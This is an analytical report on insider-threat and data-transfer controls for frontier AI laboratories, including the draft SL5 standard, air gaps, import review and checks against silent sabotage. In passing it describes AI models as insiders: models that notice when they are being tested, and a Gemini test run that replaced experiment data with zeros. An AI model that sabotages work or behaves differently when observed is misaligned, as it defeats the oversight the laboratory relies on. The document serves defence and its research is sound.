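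The third rule, that staff record where an idea came from, is probably the most useful. Experiments on persuasion suggest that people often fail to notice when a model is misleading them, so a laboratory that relies on staff to report manipulation would probably miss much of it. An engineer can record the source of an idea without having to judge whether anyone meant harm. Training could support the rule with examples of confident but false technical advice. As far as the public record shows, no AI laboratory has tested any of this, and staff might stop recording their sources if the notes slowed approval or made them look incompetent.

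Martin and Mercer suggest having models from several companies check one another's output. This could expose an error peculiar to one model, but would be less likely to catch mistakes that all the models learned from the same web pages or from each other's answers.

A model that works inside the laboratory is itself an insider, whether the laboratory built or downloaded it. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, note that most American insider-threat rules define an insider as a person and so may not cover models. They recommend testing a model in conditions close to its actual job, monitoring it continuously and deciding in advance which behaviour would lead the laboratory to revoke its access. Martin and Mercer similarly pair most measures for people with an equivalent for AI, such as testing before deployment in place of a background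 check.

The comparison between models and staff has limits. Martin and Mercer think that evaluators could assess a language model in as little as a day, whereas judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer. But models now often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour less reassuring. Thiergart and colleagues recognise misaligned models as a distinct insider threat but leave specific measures against them to later versions of their standard. A laboratory can also test and switch off only the models it controls. For a chatbot that an engineer uses at home, it has to rely on its rules for the engineer.

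### What the controls cost

Strict controls drive away some of the people a laboratory most wants. A top-secret clearance has recently taken about eight months on average, and a researcher with several offers may not wait. Gekker and colleagues warn that excessive restrictions can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people. Such restrictions can also leave the company dependent on the few people who have clearance. The SL5 draft allows recruits to start work before vetting ends, with extra safeguards. This shortens the wait but gives newcomers some access when the laboratory knows least about them.

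Suspicion based on nationality would be especially harmful. In 2022, about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a series of federal prosecutions over links with China. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but the harm would be serious even if the true figures were half as high.

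Nationality is also a poor guide to who will cause harm. Hall, Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all born in the United States. A laboratory can ask everyone about foreign ties and pressure on relatives without treating birthplace as evidence of risk. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how much a laboratory can monitor its staff. Controls aimed at AI influence on staff could be even more intrusive, because the relevant conversations happen on private phones and may concern an employee's health or marriage. Reading them would probably do more harm than good, because it would create a store of secrets useful to a blackmailer, and staff could evade it with a second phone.

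Security rules can also silence staff who object to what their employer is doing. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) gives both sides of a recent case. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

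Speaking to the Associated Press, the three researchers disputed OpenAI's account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside evaluator, was the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used it against critics.

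Either way, colleagues may conclude that raising a concern is risky. That would weaken security too, because a laboratory depends on staff to report a strange result, a careless manager or their own mistake. A frustrated employee might also turn to the press or a sympathetic stranger. RAND warns that recruiters can pretend to share an employee's ideals, including a wish for more openness or slower AI progress.

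The *Trusted Workforce Policy Index*, the US government's list of vetting rules, includes a 2022 directive on appeals by people who believe an agency used a clearance decision to retaliate against them. A private laboratory with its own clearance system would need a similar appeals process, in which someone outside the managers' chain of command makes the final decision. Before a dispute begins, the laboratory should also write down which outside evaluators and regulators staff may talk to and what staff may share with them.

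## Which controls on material entering and leaving would a laboratory need?

An engineer who believes that a bad file is good will pass every check on staff, so the laboratory also has to check the file. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has a detailed public plan for this, which starts with the layout of the network.

### The network in the SL5 draft

The laboratory develops and trains its models on the air-gapped network, and uses them internally there. Every machine on this network must be in a Red Zone, a sealed area with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling and normally no windows. Staff may not bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones into a Red Zone. The same building can contain Black Zones, which have no network path to protected information, and staff would presumably use the internet there.

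Within the network, Weight Enclaves hold the most capable models and the machines that train, run or study them. Only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and researchers cannot write and try out code interactively. The rules are looser in the rest of the network, where AI models may run experiments without full human review as long as the experiments stay on confined machines with few privileges. The strictest rules protect the weights, but much of the research that a saboteur might want to distort happens outside the enclaves.

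Encrypted lines connect the sites, and each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. An enclave must fit inside a single facility and must not have a direct network link to another enclave. Staff must move anything large between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several data centres may therefore be impossible or require new methods. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, exchanging training updates once a day on physical media.

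Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft gives no figure, but suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100,000 bits a second. Copying the weights out would take about five years, but the same line could carry roughly 2,000 words of text every second. The method works only while the weights are far larger than the output the laboratory needs.

Data from outside first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software there screens it for poisoned training data and content designed to manipulate a model, and quarantines anything suspicious. The draft is inconsistent about the next step. Its summary requires both automated detection and human review for all external data, but its detailed rules require people to review only quarantined data, and allow them to review just a sample of that. Under those rules, nobody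 has to look at a file that the software doesn't flag. A laboratory worried about subtle sabotage should follow the summary, at least for code and models.

Thiergart and colleagues list several questions that they cannot yet answer, some of which affect whether the requirements would work.

| Subject | What the draft requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lines between sites | Two encryption devices in series | Whether long-distance lines can withstand a hostile state |
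| Weight Enclaves | A hardware limit on outgoing data | The limit itself, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building |
| Incoming data | Staging, screening and some human review | Whether anyone can reliably detect hostile content, and how to certify the detectors |
| AI chips | Hardware that runs only signed code | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |
| Buildings | Construction based on US rules for secret facilities | Whether approval by the laboratory's own security officer means much |

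This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It has no detailed rules for USB drives, and laboratories are expected to adopt most of the controls in existing government standards.

### Rules for drives and discs

The draft builds on a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces the catalogue's basic rule on media, which requires an organisation to restrict or prohibit chosen types of media on chosen systems and to ban any portable drive with no identifiable owner. According to Open Security Architecture, NIST requires the ban because identifying an owner lets an organisation make someone responsible for dealing with a drive's known vulnerabilities.

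NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives more practical advice. OT, or operational technology, means computers that control physical equipment, as at Natanz. NIST recommends that organisations buy their own drives, authorise only named people to use them for stated purposes, and treat all other drives as untrusted. A label can show who may use a drive, on which system and why. Staff should keep drives locked away, scan them before and after use, and reformat them before using them on different equipment. Computers should not start programs automatically from a drive, and should raise an alert when someone inserts one.

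An inventory of drives would have helped after the agent.btz infection, when investigators collected thousands of drives but never found the one that started it. NIST's advice also covers CDs and DVDs, which matters because Chelsea Manning copied files to a disc while the Defense Department's ban on USB drives was in force.

### Following one import

An engineer might want to bring in an open-weight model that writes code, so that colleagues have less reason to ask a chatbot at home. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) that no single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk of moving data. The NCSC recommends a sequence of checks that gradually builds confidence in the data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

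The engineer begins with a written request. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which NCSC wrote with American and other agencies, recommends that a request for a new connection to industrial equipment record the purpose, benefit, acceptable risk, possible harm, any new dependence on outside services and the senior person responsible. The same list suits a request to move a file. Before agent.btz, staff routinely moved files on USB drives, and a written request would have made somebody weigh the risk.

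The laboratory would next need a record of each model's origin, listing its maker, exact version, source, licence, required software and whatever is known about its training data. This addresses a problem that the House committees found with Chinese models, which anyone can rename and build into another product. Tom Tapley of the software company Sonatype writes in Intelligence Community News' *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* that almost no classified network keeps such a record for models. The article is sponsored, and Sonatype sells tools for the purpose, but it includes a useful example. Sonatype scanned the components in some flight-control software and found no problems, but a third of them had no usable version number, so the scanner could not have matched them to a known flaw.

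The laboratory then checks the maker's cryptographic signature, which shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. If there is no signature, staff can compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with one the maker has published. This check is meant to catch tampered software of the kind used by GoldenJackal, the spy group that attacked isolated computers in Europe. But a valid signature does not show that the maker trained the model honestly or well.

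A separate machine scans the file before it reaches the isolated network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires Australian agencies to scan every manual import and to quarantine anything that fails until someone has reviewed it. For transfers between networks with different levels of trust, the NCSC also expects hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content, because the software that opens a file may have flaws. An up-to-date scan would have had a fair chance of finding agent.btz, because it was a variant of a known worm.

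Two people then decide whether to admit the model. They can read the code that loads it but can't interpret its weights, so they must rely on the record, the scan and the model's answers in tests. Requiring two people makes it harder for an insider to act alone, as ByteDance's intern allegedly did.

If they approve, the file crosses through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. Logiq, a British contractor, says that small isolated sites may use controlled removable media and a scanning station, while larger ones may automate one-way transfer. A diode replaces the USB drives that people carried between networks, which all 17 toolkits in ESET's survey exploited. The NCSC stresses that a diode controls only the direction of travel and does not make the contents safe.

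The model first runs in a restricted area, on a machine that cannot reach other systems. Engineers give it coding tasks with known answers and watch for attempts to do anything else. The later version of Stuxnet copied itself across trusted networks, which a restricted area would have made much harder. A short trial may still miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, so the laboratory should keep checking the model's code after wider release.

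A laboratory would need to log every step of a transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate says logs should show who authorised each transfer, what moved, when, why and how, and where it came from or went. Agencies must check all transfer logs for their secret and top-secret systems at least once a month. After the agent.btz infection, an American commander waited more than a month to learn how many computers were on the network. With a good log, a laboratory could find within minutes every machine that had received a bad file.

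### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Two reviewers who always trust the same AI assistant are little better than one, but most reviewers would probably rely on it for only some of their work. Suppose 1,000 faulty files arrive, and the two reviewers and the assistant each miss 10% of them. If the reviewers worked independently, only 10 files, or 1%, would get past both.

If both accept the assistant's verdict on half of the files, they will both miss 50 of those 500, plus about five of the 500 they judge independently, for a total of 55, or 5.5%. If they rely on the assistant for nine files in ten, they will both miss 91, almost as many as one reviewer working alone would miss.

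The percentages are illustrative, but a laboratory could measure its own by adding 200 known, harmless faults to the files under review and recording which ones each reviewer missed. If two reviewers each missed 20 and their errors were independent, they would be expected to miss about two of the same faults. Fifteen in common would mean they were relying on the same source or had the same blind spot. The laboratory could then have one of them work without an AI assistant.

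### What leaves the laboratory

Results, software and old equipment eventually have to leave a laboratory. Australian rules require a trusted person to review and digitally sign any data leaving a secret or top-secret system. Staff who export the data by hand must then verify the signature and search the text for keywords. Such a rule would have required Peter Williams, a senior manager, to get someone else's approval before taking out his employer's hacking tools, if it covered people at his level.

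The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MP-5* summarises a requirement to document each journey that media make outside controlled areas and to keep someone accountable throughout. NIST also says that staff should wipe a drive before disposing of it and record that they did so.

The SL5 network allows no outside connections, so a company that offered a model to customers over the internet would have to release a copy of the weights to a less protected system. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of frontier models' value to come from research inside the company, which would make this less of a problem. A company that depended on sales to the public would still have to decide which models were safe enough to move off the network.

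### Checks against silent damage

A fault that shifts results slightly, as fast16 did, could pass every check at the boundary. The best defence is to repeat important results on a system that shares as little as possible with the first, with separately written code, chips from another supplier and a fresh copy of the data. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to encryption devices, quoting NIST's advice that diverse technology protects against "common mode failures", in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. NIST also warns that diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

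Detecting a small fault by repeating experiments takes many runs, because training involves chance and scores vary even without a fault. Suppose that test scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, and that a fault lowers them by 0.3. By the usual statistical standards, the laboratory would need about 44 runs on each system to be reasonably sure of seeing the difference, and no company would repeat its largest training run that many times. Smaller calculations are easier to check. For example, both systems can perform a single training step on identical inputs, and any difference larger than rounding error needs an explanation.

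Another check compares the running code with the version reviewers approved. The comparison must not depend on the suspect machine, which could hide changes, as Stuxnet did from engineers who inspected the control code. In the SL5 draft, AI chips verify signatures before they run anything and use hardware-protected keys to report which software they started with. The laboratory should compare data in the same way. In the test by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini replaced an experiment's data with zeros. A comparison with the approved file would have revealed the change before three hours of training were wasted.

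Clean backups let the laboratory return to a version it trusts. SysArt, a consultancy, advises keeping at least one working copy of the software, model and settings inside the isolated environment, because otherwise recovery becomes "another release request". A saboteur's fault could be months old when someone finds it, so one copy may not be enough. The laboratory needs dated copies that nobody can alter. It should also record which version of the screening software checked each batch of data, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend, so that it can scan old imports again when the software improves. Even with backups, a fault discovered after 60 days may mean repeating 60 days of work.

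### The cost in time and patience

Isolation slows repairs as well as research. Tapley writes that a fix has to wait for the next transfer across the air gap, which takes days if transfers are weekly and up to three months if they are exceptional. False alarms add to the queue of fixes. Sonatype found 47 breaches of its security policy in the supporting tools for the flight-control software, but the most prominent concerned a test component that was never part of the finished product, so fixing it would have wasted a transfer.

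Review also takes staff time. If 500 researchers each request one import a month, and two reviewers each spend an hour on every request, the reviews take 1,000 hours a month, enough work for six or seven full-time people. The waiting is probably a greater burden. A researcher used to downloading a library in seconds might wait three days for it, then discover that it needs another library. The laboratory can shorten the wait by importing a large set of popular libraries every week, before anyone asks for them, and can help researchers plan by telling them how long each review will take.

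The Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the SL5 task force, acknowledges that combining this level of security with productivity would require unprecedented coordination. Anthropic has tried to measure the lost productivity, but no AI company appears to have published a figure. SysArt and Sonatype, which sell help to organisations with isolated systems, don't describe what it is like to train a frontier model behind an air gap. The best evidence of how long people will tolerate such controls is still the American military's 2008 ban on USB drives, which officers in the field resented and the Defense Department relaxed after 15 months.

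### How much of this anyone has tested

Independent specialists have tested some of the equipment. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) describes how a British company's product for moving data between networks met the NCSC's expectations for resilience against cyberattack. It is a promotional case study, so a positive result was to be expected. The SL5 draft similarly accepts only encryption devices whose cryptographic components have passed validation under a US federal standard.

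The British rules for such products are changing. UKAuthority reported that the NCSC had developed its earlier 13 principles through pilot projects and tests by commercial laboratories. In May 2026 the NCSC replaced them with six principles for new systems and promised templates for secure transfers later, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Digital Watch notes that the old principles will remain part of the NCSC's product assurance for now. The NCSC was still discussing its approach with companies in October, according to techUK's *Cross domain*.

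Nobody appears to have published a test of the complete process at an AI laboratory, from an engineer's request to a model in daily use. The SL5 task force plans to build prototypes. Its draft also requires laboratories to test whether data can escape and to examine a sample of chips before accepting them, but the laboratories would run those tests themselves. In a more convincing test, outsiders would submit imports containing harmless planted faults, without warning the reviewers, and publish how many reached use.
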